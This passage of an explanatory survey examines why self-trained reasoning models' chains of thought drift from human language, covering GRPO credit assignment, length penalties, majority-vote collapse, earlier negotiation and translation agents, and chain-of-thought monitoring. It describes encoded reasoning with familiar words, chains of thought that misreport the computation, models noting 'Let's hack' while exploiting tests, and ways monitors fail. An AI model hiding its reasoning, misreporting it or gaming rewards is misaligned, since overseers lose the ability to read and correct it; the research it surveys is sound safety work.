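# Why self-trained models' reasoning drifts from human language, and whether strong priors prevent it

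## What is a self-trained reasoning model, and what does it mean for its reasoning to drift?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Developers make such models largely by having a language model attempt problems, scoring the attempts and training the model on the result, many times over. The model is self-trained because it learns from text it wrote itself. Its first CoTs read much like a person's rough working. With more training, their wording or form can move away from what a human reader would expect, a change called drift. Drift matters to developers because they read CoTs, or have other models read them, to check what a model is doing.

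### Base models and their first chains of thought

A self-trained reasoning model starts as a base model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train the base model on a very large body of mostly human-written text, so it gives high probability to continuations that a person might write.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models would reason in steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples, such as the eight they wrote by hand. In one problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only questions and answers. When the examples also included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.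 The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school-level word problems.

These early CoTs resembled human writing because people wrote both the base model's training text and the examples in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues had the model produce a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, so the content mattered. The exact style mattered less, since examples by three different annotators and a deliberately terse set all beat the no-reasoning baseline by a wide margin.

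The content of the CoT matters partly because of how the models are built. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the CoT as working memory for a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models at the time. Information moves from a transformer's earlier layers to its later ones, and can return to an early layer only through a token the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, though this argument doesn't require the text to be good English.

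### Training on successful attempts: STaR

Hand-written reasoning is expensive. In 2022, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, described a way to turn a handful of examples of it into a large training set. The method needs a pretrained model and a collection of problems with known answers.

1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write a rationale, which is their word for a CoT, and an answer to each problem.
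2. Throw away every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the attempts that remain.
4. Use the newly trained model to attempt the problems again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

In this loop, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. They give the model the correct answer as a hint, have it write a rationale that leads to that answer, and train it on the rationale with the hint removed. With this addition, they taught a six-billion-parameter model to add numbers of up to five digits. At the start, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums right overall, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without rationales.

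Nobody checks the rationales themselves. The method assumes that rationales ending in right answers are better than those ending in wrong ones, which is mostly true. When Wei and colleagues read 50 CoTs behind correct answers, they found only two that had reached the answer by coincidence. But a filter that checks only answers would keep all 50, however they were worded. Each round restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, but the latest model generates the rationales, so a habit of phrasing can still pass from one round to the next through the training data.

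### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer or result. Full reinforcement learning keeps updating the same model instead of restarting, and learns from failures as well as successes.

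*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run in detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a base model directly, with no worked examples, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on how the reasoning was worded. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

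The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage Aᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

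GRPO with an outcome reward gives this one number to every token in the attempt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the reason. The only reward comes at the end, so the reward still to come is the same from whichever token one starts counting. Subtract the same group average and the result is the same advantage everywhere. In a correct attempt of 3,000 tokens, the decisive step gets +1.73, and so does a false start that the model later abandoned, and so does a stray word in another language. (The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate a separate signal for each token, as *FIPO* (2026) notes.)

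Tokens that receive equal credit can still have their probabilities changed by different amounts, because the size of the update also depends on how probable each token already was. A token with a probability of 99% has little room to rise. The full GRPO objective also caps the incentive for large changes and includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

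### What a prior is

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different ways of reasoning before the training in question starts. Suppose a model writes 98 of every 100 attempts in plain English, and 40% of these succeed. It writes the other 2 in a private shorthand, and 60% of those succeed. Keeping only the successes leaves, on average, 39.2 English attempts and 1.2 shorthand ones. A model that imitated these exactly would use the shorthand about 3% of the time, up from 2%.

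Each further round multiplies the odds in favor of the notation by 1.5, as long as the success rates stay the same. In the tenth round, it appears in more than half of the attempts. If the model had started with only 2 clipped attempts in 10,000, this would have taken 22 rounds. The lower starting rate is a stronger prior, in the sense that more reward is needed to overcome it, but making the notation a hundred times rarer at the start only slightly more than doubles the time. In a run with 512 attempts per step, a form that rare would also appear only about once in ten steps, and training can reward it only when it appears. If the two ways of writing succeeded equally often, selection would favor neither.

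Korbak and colleagues think that pretraining gives real models a strong "natural language prior", and that this prior is why the models tend to use the CoT much as people use language.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use "drift", "neuralese", "steganography" and "unfaithfulness" loosely. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, has a category for unfamiliar language, which includes compressed ungrammatical sentences, mixed human languages and invented ones. It recommends that people stop calling this neuralese (usually a name for reasoning in a model's internal numbers) or steganography (hiding a message inside innocent text). This table uses the apple problem to show the differences. The example texts are invented, and in every row the model goes on to answer 9.

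| What has changed | What the model writes first |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | They had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3. Buying 6 makes 9. |
| Unfamiliar language | 23 use20 →3, 再买6 →9 ok |
| Familiar words with new meanings | Salmon-tuna without salmon-plankton is tuna. Add orca for kraken. |
| Readable text that misreports the computation | They had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3. Buying 6 makes 9. |
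| Reasoning no longer written | . . . . . . |

The row with unfamiliar language still includes every step. The Chinese characters mean "then buy", and a patient reader can work out the rest.

The fish example comes from Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They trained a model on CoTs that replaced the digits 0 to 9 with plankton, minnow, salmon, tuna and so on up to kraken. The word "salmon" in a problem about apples is easy to notice. Their definition also covers codes that are harder to spot, such as using innocuous function words for arithmetic operations, so that "so" means subtract and "then" means add. The prose could look ordinary, but readers couldn't follow the calculation from the words' usual meanings. To detect such codes, Liu and colleagues have another model paraphrase the CoT, which destroys any private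 use of particular words, and measure whether the original answer becomes less probable. The term semantic drift covers changes of meaning that build up over training, whether or not there is any aim to hide something.

The misreporting text is identical to the healthy one, but the model got to 9 in a different way. Liu and colleagues built a version of this by adding the correct answer to each question and training a model to write out the usual working anyway. Closer reading would not expose the misreporting, because nothing is wrong with the text. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as telling the model to skip its reasoning and measuring how probable the same answer remains. Rationalization in STaR also produces text in this way, since the model writes its reasoning with the answer given as a hint, which is then deleted. The trained model may still use such steps properly later,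 when it has no hint.

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, it does the work in its internal activations, which researchers call latent reasoning. The visible text may be dots, or fluent prose about something else. A capable model can solve 23 − 20 + 6 without written working, but it needs written working once a problem is hard enough, and that limit is rising. OpenAI writes in its own documentation that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

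In the strict sense, reasoning drifts when its language changes, either because the model writes in unfamiliar language or because its words take on new meanings. A model can also start to misreport its reasoning or leave some of it unwritten while its prose still reads normally.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a human, or a weaker model, can read and follow the CoT. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow and entirely in the language of the prompt). Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4. The clipped apple text would lose points for its Chinese even if the reader knew Chinese. They separately score coverage, which is whether the CoT contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A CoT in code can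 have full coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step.

Faithfulness is how far the CoT reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Emmons and colleagues argue that researchers cannot currently measure faithfulness directly because they cannot fully interpret the computation inside a large model.

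Monitorability is the more practical notion. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, so a faithful CoT in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French. The paper's score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears, so random guessing gets 0.25.

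A CoT can have one of these properties and lack another. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4. Its CoT is then not fully faithful, strictly speaking, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that any monitor that knows the fact can follow along. Monitors can also fail when nothing is missing from the CoT. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jurors had the code, the CoT, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 test cases, they chose the right grade 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case, all three jurors accepted a fluent explanation of a memory error that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

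*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) classifies monitoring failures in a similar way. The CoT may omit the relevant information, it may express it in a way that is hard to understand, or it may state it clearly and the monitor may still get it wrong. Restoring ordinary English helps mainly with the second kind of failure.

### Why people want to read the reasoning

Models often write in their CoT that they are exploiting a flaw in a test; Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example. A monitor that reads such a line can flag the action for review or block it. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI already monitors the CoT of agents it runs internally. After a hacking incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said that this monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running, according to Davies and Bearman.

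In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organizations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It called the readable CoT a fragile opportunity for safety. The first threat it listed was drift away from legible text as developers scale up reinforcement learning. In earlier training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome rewards don't come from such data, so they might no longer favor legibility, especially once developers spend far more computing power on this stage. Korbak and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which language models trained on outcome rewards had moved away from legible English, but they presented the danger to reasoning models as a possibility and did not measure it. They also wrote that the field did not yet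 understand well what kinds and amounts of training pressure would make a CoT significantly harder to monitor.

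## Why would training on its own successes change the language a model reasons in?

An outcome reward is the same for plain English and private shorthand if both lead to the right answer. That allows the language to change during training but doesn't explain why it would. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible causes, several of which could affect the same model.

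### Seven proposed causes

The most discussed possibility is that the model finds a more efficient language. For example, a few English words might take on narrower senses, or the model might switch between two human languages more and more often until they merge. These changes would last because they help the model solve problems.

Strange text could also be an **accidental by-product** of training. 1a3orn calls this a spandrel, the biologists' word for a by-product of evolution. A model may keep repeating a word that happened to occur in successful attempts, just as an athlete who wins in red socks may go on wearing them.

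In **context refresh**, an in-between case, the strange text carries no reasoning but still helps. A model's next words depend heavily on its recent ones, so a model stuck on a bad approach may do better once a hundred tokens of filler separate it from that approach.

In **deliberate obfuscation**, the model would write strangely because people are reading its reasoning. In **natural drift**, its language changes for no reason, as the speech of people isolated on an island does over centuries. In **conflicting habits**, two routines that work well separately are active at once and produce garbled text, much as a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

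A seventh candidate is **compression**. Long CoTs use a lot of compute, so developers often give a higher reward for shorter ones, and the model may learn to drop words. This could make the text harder to read without improving the reasoning.

The first six predictions in this table are 1a3orn's.

| Cause | What to expect if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient language | Removing the strange words hurts accuracy a great deal. Their frequencies follow the same statistical curve (the Zipf-Mandelbrot law) as words in human languages. |
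| Accidental residue | Removing them hurts little or not at all. |
| Context refresh | They come in large blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat. Models with tools write fewer, because a tool call also breaks up a repetitive pattern. |
| Deliberate obfuscation | They are more common where the model has reason to think someone is checking on it. |
| Natural drift | Making the model use ordinary language costs no accuracy. |
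| Conflicting habits | They appear on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two distant topics, and do not become much more common over training. |
| Compression | The strange version takes fewer tokens than the plain one. |

### How an idle phrase earns credit

Residue and drift both depend on GRPO giving every token in an attempt the same credit. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The phrase "hmm, okay" appears in three correct attempts and one wrong one, but doesn't affect any of the answers. Its net credit is 3 − 1 = +2, while the attempts without it have a net credit of 1 − 3 = −2, so the update makes the model more likely to write "hmm, okay".

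For any group of G attempts, the sum works out as

net credit = G × q(1 − q) × (s₁ − s₀) / σ

Here q is the share of attempts that contain the phrase, s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with and without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the expression equals 8 × 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 2.

If the phrase has no connection with success, s₁ and s₀ differ only by chance. When four of eight attempts are correct and four contain the phrase, there is a 51% chance that exactly two of the attempts with the phrase are correct, which gives the phrase zero credit. Its credit is +2 in 23% of cases, −2 in another 23%, and +4 or −4 in the remaining 3%, so the expected credit is zero.

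The phrase can drift even when its expected credit is zero, because the credit from lucky and unlucky groups adds up to a random walk. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of groups. If the phrase kept appearing in half of the attempts, that distance would be about 15 units of credit after 100 groups and 150 after 10,000. The outcome reward doesn't pull the phrase back to the rate at which people use it. If the phrase spreads to all eight attempts, its credit is 4 − 4 = 0 every time. The reward then can't remove it even if it does some harm, because there are no attempts without it to compare against.

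A phrase that slightly improves the model's chance of success does better in a long training run. An average gain of 0.1 per group adds up to only 10 after 100 groups, which luck could easily outweigh, but to 1,000 after 10,000 groups. Random drift therefore mainly affects choices that make almost no difference to success. There may be many of these, since most things can be said in several ways in English.

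*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a forum post that its author labels very speculative, adds that strange words should get more and more credit as training raises the average reward. But GRPO subtracts the average reward, so each correct attempt gets less credit as successes become more common. PPO, the algorithm the post discusses, also subtracts an estimate of the expected reward.

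### Undeserved credit in real training

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, looked for undeserved credit in a real training run. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the successful attempts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, during its first 50 GRPO updates. Each batch they analyzed contained 1,942 to 3,119 tokens inside marked errors, and all of them received positive credit. The errors included miscalculations and irrelevant detours that the model later corrected or bypassed.

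Their remedy, TACO, gives less positive credit to unusually surprising tokens. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. TACO compares this with the probability-weighted average surprise of all possible next tokens, and reduces the credit when the difference exceeds a threshold. A rare word therefore keeps its full credit where the model's probability is spread over many tokens, but loses some where the probability is concentrated on a different token. Averaged over eight benchmarks, accuracy rose from 28.6% with ordinary GRPO to 31.8% with TACO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 40.6% to 43.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Much of the credit that TACO withheld was therefore probably not helping. Lou and colleagues also simulated a simple decision problem and found that giving every step the same credit did more harm when attempts were longer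 or groups were smaller.

The random walk in the "hmm, okay" example is a simplification, because random credit can have lopsided effects in a real network. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on two versions of the language model OLMo-2-7B, saved before and after a short period of additional pretraining. Both were trained on the same responses with the same randomly assigned rewards. The later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version's ended no higher than 9.5%. The rewards contained no information about which responses were right, so the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

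Researchers disagree about why random rewards can help, and some attribute the reported gains to flaws in the evaluations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers clipping, the cap that PPO and GRPO put on large changes, as a possible explanation. With a typical cap of 20% per update, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2%. A token already at 90% can't rise by 20%, so the cap never limits its increase. Clipping may therefore favor text that was already likely. If so, it would help preserve English early in a run, and would equally preserve any strange habit the model acquired later.

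### Text that rides along with success

A useless phrase can also spread because of what it appears next to. Suppose a model often writes "hmm, okay" just before checking its arithmetic, and checking leads to more correct answers. Training makes both the checking and the phrase more common, even though checking without the phrase would have received the same reward.

Caleb Biddulph calls reasoning of this kind vestigial in the forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. One of his examples is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model decides on loan applications and earns reward by following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The trained model followed the rule while writing CoTs about other things. At Biddulph's request, Arditi then had the model decide without a CoT. Its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time with a CoT, compared with 73.6% without one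 under the original instructions and 81.3% without one under instructions that asked only for a decision.

Biddulph thinks the CoT had become mostly unnecessary and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. But a drop of 18 to 26 points would also be expected if the CoT still helped the model reach its answers.

Arditi and colleagues also tried different rules, and the results are better evidence that training reinforces whatever text accompanies success. After training, the model usually mentioned the relevant fact more often if mentioning it had gone with correct decisions before training, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. For example, when the hidden rule was to approve people with negative net income, a model that discussed income would tend to favor the wrong applicants. Chains of thought that ignored income, or focused on an applicant's master's degree, ended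 in the rewarded decision more often.

The reward constrains a model's written reasoning least when the model can do the task without writing anything down. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each chain of thought (CoT) short at every possible point and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. By this measure, the answer depended less on the CoT after training in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the CoT alone.

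Both measures reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much as one trained to reason first. On a matrix puzzle, for example, accuracy rose while the CoT shrank to a vague plan with no worked steps. Such CoTs lost content but stayed in human language, so this isn't drift in the strict sense. It does show that the reward can stop constraining the text even while accuracy improves.

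### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

Meta saw unreadable text return while training its Code World Model, a 2025 language model for programming research. According to *CWM* (2025), the model's technical paper, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where one attempt could include 128 rounds of reasoning and tool use and fill a context of 131,000 tokens. A short stretch of gibberish is a small part of such an attempt, and if the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the gibberish as much as the line that fixed the bug.

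We would expect the fall and later rise if selection first removes the gibberish that ruins attempts. The model can recover from the gibberish that remains, so the difference between s₁ and s₀ is close to zero and luck has more influence. But the same pattern would appear if the surviving gibberish had become useful, for instance as a context refresh.

Meta had removed the KL penalty from this run as unnecessary, so the run lacked that pull toward the starting model. Meta stopped the increase in gibberish by rejecting any attempt that contained a token that was rare in general and had a probability below roughly one in 950,000 at that point. The rule wouldn't catch familiar words with new meanings, because those tokens are not rare. Both this rule and TACO also depend on the model assigning low probability to its own strange output, which it no longer does once it has learned to produce that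 output regularly.

### Compression under length penalties

A reward based only on the outcome gives the model no reason to be brief. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. To shorten chains of thought, developers add a length penalty, often only to correct answers so that the model gains nothing by failing quickly.

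Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used this reward for a correct answer:

reward = 1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

A wrong answer gets 0. The mean and standard deviation of length come from the correct attempts at the same problem, so the penalty still allows long solutions to hard problems. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, any correct answer still earns more than a wrong one. A correct answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85.

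They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model this way for only 100 steps. The original model had written more than a page in response to "How much is 1+1?". With α = 0.1, its average response on a set of competition problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and it lost one percentage point of accuracy. With α = 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens on school-level problems and 22% fewer on the harder AIME than the same model trained without the penalty. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used a blunter method, cutting off responses at a fixed length. With better-tuned training, this shortened output by more than 70% and still gave higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared.

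A length penalty also lets training change the CoT on problems the model has already mastered, because shorter correct attempts earn more than longer ones. Arora and Zanette calculate that, if the rewards are evenly spread and the trainer divides by their standard deviation as GRPO does, the shortest answer in an all-correct group has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, however small the penalty's weight α is. Without a length penalty, a correct attempt gets the same advantage when only 4 of 16 succeed. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation shortened responses so fast that accuracy fell sharply, so they left that step out.

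None of this shows that the shorter text departs from ordinary language. A model can save tokens by skipping redundant steps, such as a third check of 1 + 1, which leaves the rest readable, or by dropping articles and verbs. Biddulph suggests that models can start dropping words even without an explicit penalty on length, because an attempt that runs out of time or room in the context window gets no reward.

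In a later post, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, 1a3orn looked for compression in DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. In the test problems, the model had to work out the order of events named after animals. As each CoT went on, the model dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. Many of the abbreviations saved no tokens, although the result looked like an invented shorthand. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. One clipped passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

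The model seems to have been imitating how people write notes. 1a3orn also cites a chain of thought that contained a meaningless Chinese phrase, 也不知到, in place of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

These examples are evidence against the idea that models build a new language to save tokens, but they are consistent with a weaker form of compression. Dropping verbs does save tokens, so a length penalty could favor the whole style of hurried human notes, including abbreviations that save no tokens.

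A small informal experiment also provides evidence against compression. It compared the chains of thought of Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning with those of a version trained only to follow instructions and made to think before answering. If reinforcement learning packs more information into each token, the choice of tokens should become more varied. Instead, the entropy of the token frequencies, which measures this variety, was about 0.7 bits lower after reinforcement learning. This evidence is weak because training may first remove varied but useless wording and only later compress what remains, and a comparison of two finished models can't show the order. Token frequencies also ignore context, so they only roughly measure how much information the text carries.

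### When the model's own majority answer is the reward

In all these cases, an external check determines whether an answer is right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues removed that check in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that agreed with the most common answer. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so agreement is a reasonable substitute for correctness at first.

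At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the base model on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. But with DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, its reward jumped and its KL divergence from the base model rose sharply. The model was now writing what Shafayat and colleagues describe as essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the problem.

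That behavior maximizes the reward. If all 32 attempts give the same answer, each earns a reward of 1, even if the model ignores the problem and does no useful reasoning. Random text may even have helped by making the answer depend less on the question. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse.

A model trained on the same problems with true answers kept improving slowly past the point where the model trained on its own majority answers collapsed, so training on its own text wasn't enough to destroy the reasoning. The collapse came from letting the changing model set its own target. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the fixed base model instead, training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also held off the collapse, even over three passes through the data. Another remedy was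 to stop training at peak performance, which they detected using known answers for 1% of the problems.

They also trained the model on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. It settled on a single answer to almost every problem but stayed accurate. Once all attempts at a problem agree, their advantages are zero and training on it stops. With only 30 problems, this happened before the model had learned to give one answer to everything.

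### Telling the causes apart

The collapse under majority voting has the clearest explanation, because Shafayat and colleagues changed the source of the reward but kept the same problems. It is also the case least like ordinary reasoning training, in which the answer has to be right. Most of the evidence about the strange text that appears even when training rewards correct answers is observational.

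The evidence counts against some of the candidate explanations. If models were deliberately obfuscating, they should use more strange words when they suspect that someone is checking on them, but 1a3orn notes that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used one of its favorite strange words slightly more often on science problems than in safety tests. Outcome rewards also give a model no reason to hide anything, unless the developer penalizes what the chain of thought (CoT) contains. Conflicting habits would not by themselves produce a large increase over training, so they poorly explain the late return of gibberish that Meta saw. Compression can't explain why a model would repeat one word ten times in a row.

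Choosing between a more efficient language, context refresh and accidental residue is harder. One test is to delete the strange words and see how far accuracy falls. The three explanations predict that it will fall "a great deal", "somewhat" and "little" respectively, with no numbers to separate them. Deletion also makes the model continue from a kind of text it would not have written, which may lower accuracy even if the words were useless. Arditi's loan test has the same weakness. To test natural drift, researchers can instead require ordinary language and measure how much performance falls. DeepSeek found a slight drop when it rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for consistent language, and 1a3orn takes this as a sign that drift is not the full explanation.

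The reason a model uses a strange word may also change during training. In 1a3orn's example, the word starts as residue, survives because it happens to break up repetitive thinking, and later becomes useful in the reasoning itself. A deletion test would then give different results at different points in the same run.

Commenters on 1a3orn's later post disagree about whether drift happens by default. One argues that outcome rewards substantially shift the meanings of words unless developers intervene, and cites versions of o3 from before its safety training. Another replies that nearly every other company's models, including some more capable than o3, write CoTs much closer to ordinary English. Most of those companies have not disclosed whether they trained on the CoT itself, so it is unclear whether the outcome reward didn't change their models' English or some other part of the training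 preserved it.

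## Did earlier self-trained systems leave human language, and what brought them back?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers trained agents to negotiate, translate, describe pictures and play a board game, and several of these agents moved away from human language or human conventions. The agents were tiny networks by current standards, and none wrote a chain of thought. They still matter because researchers could compare their messages with correct English, and could train the same agents with and without a constraint meant to keep them close to human behavior.

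### The negotiation agents of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The two exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and each then recorded its version of the deal. If the records differed, both scored zero.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practiced negotiating with each other, with their scores as the reward. When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents during this practice, the dialogue diverged from human language. The agents had to understand each other to record the same deal, but they didn't have to use English. If one agent produced an odd phrase and the other happened to respond well, training could reinforce the phrase and the response. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything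 else", which meant that the bot would take three items and leave the rest.

Lewis and colleagues used two methods to keep their agent's language close to human language. They let only one agent learn and paired it with a frozen model trained only to imitate human dialogues. A private shorthand would have been little use with that partner, which couldn't adapt to it. They also gave the learning agent one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

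With both anchors, the agent's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower means more human-like. The paper mentions the divergence under joint training in a single sentence, without figures, so we can't tell which anchor did more to limit the rise.

Because its partner was frozen, the agent learned to beat that partner in particular. Its average score was 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen model but only 4.3 against people, who were more likely to walk away without a deal. Agents trained or equipped to maximize their score often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked better on the model than on humans. The strongest version also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, so its sentences were still good English but those words no longer signaled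 agreement. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned that such openings usually come just before the end of a negotiation.

Facebook's researchers changed the training setup and carried on, as Fortune explains. Mike Lewis's stated reason for the change, quoted in The Independent, was that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". A Facebook spokesperson told the trade publication eWEEK that inventing a language wasn't what the researchers had set out to study. The Telegraph's headline, however, was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear.

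### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used a translation task to measure the drift. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Each agent had already learned its half of the task, so the messages between them started out as English.

The table reports BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A drop in the English score means drift.

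| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the initial training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German agent only, English agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, no anchor | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with that reward and one for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without an anchor, "an old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black" followed by "table" six times. The German agent still produced the German for "man", even though the English no longer contained the word. One unanchored model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where "child" belonged, although no training text connected the two words.

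The first anchor was a separate language model that scored how probable each message was as English. It restored much of the grammar, but a message can be perfect English and have nothing to do with the French. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents that might say "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a second reward for how well a separate model could match the message to the photograph that the French sentence described. With the language-model reward alone, the messages scored as slightly more probable English than with both rewards but were further from the correct translation, so judging the two systems by fluency would have ranked them in the wrong order.

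Drift didn't make these agents better at the task, either. Anchored agents produced better German than unanchored agents, perhaps because the anchors narrowed the search to languages that already worked. Drift also didn't compress the language, since unanchored agents' messages grew so long and repetitive that Lee and colleagues had to cap their length.

### Fluent, true and still misleading

A year later, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand such agents. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the right scene. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model. On pairs of similar scenes, people who read its captions chose correctly 78% of the time.

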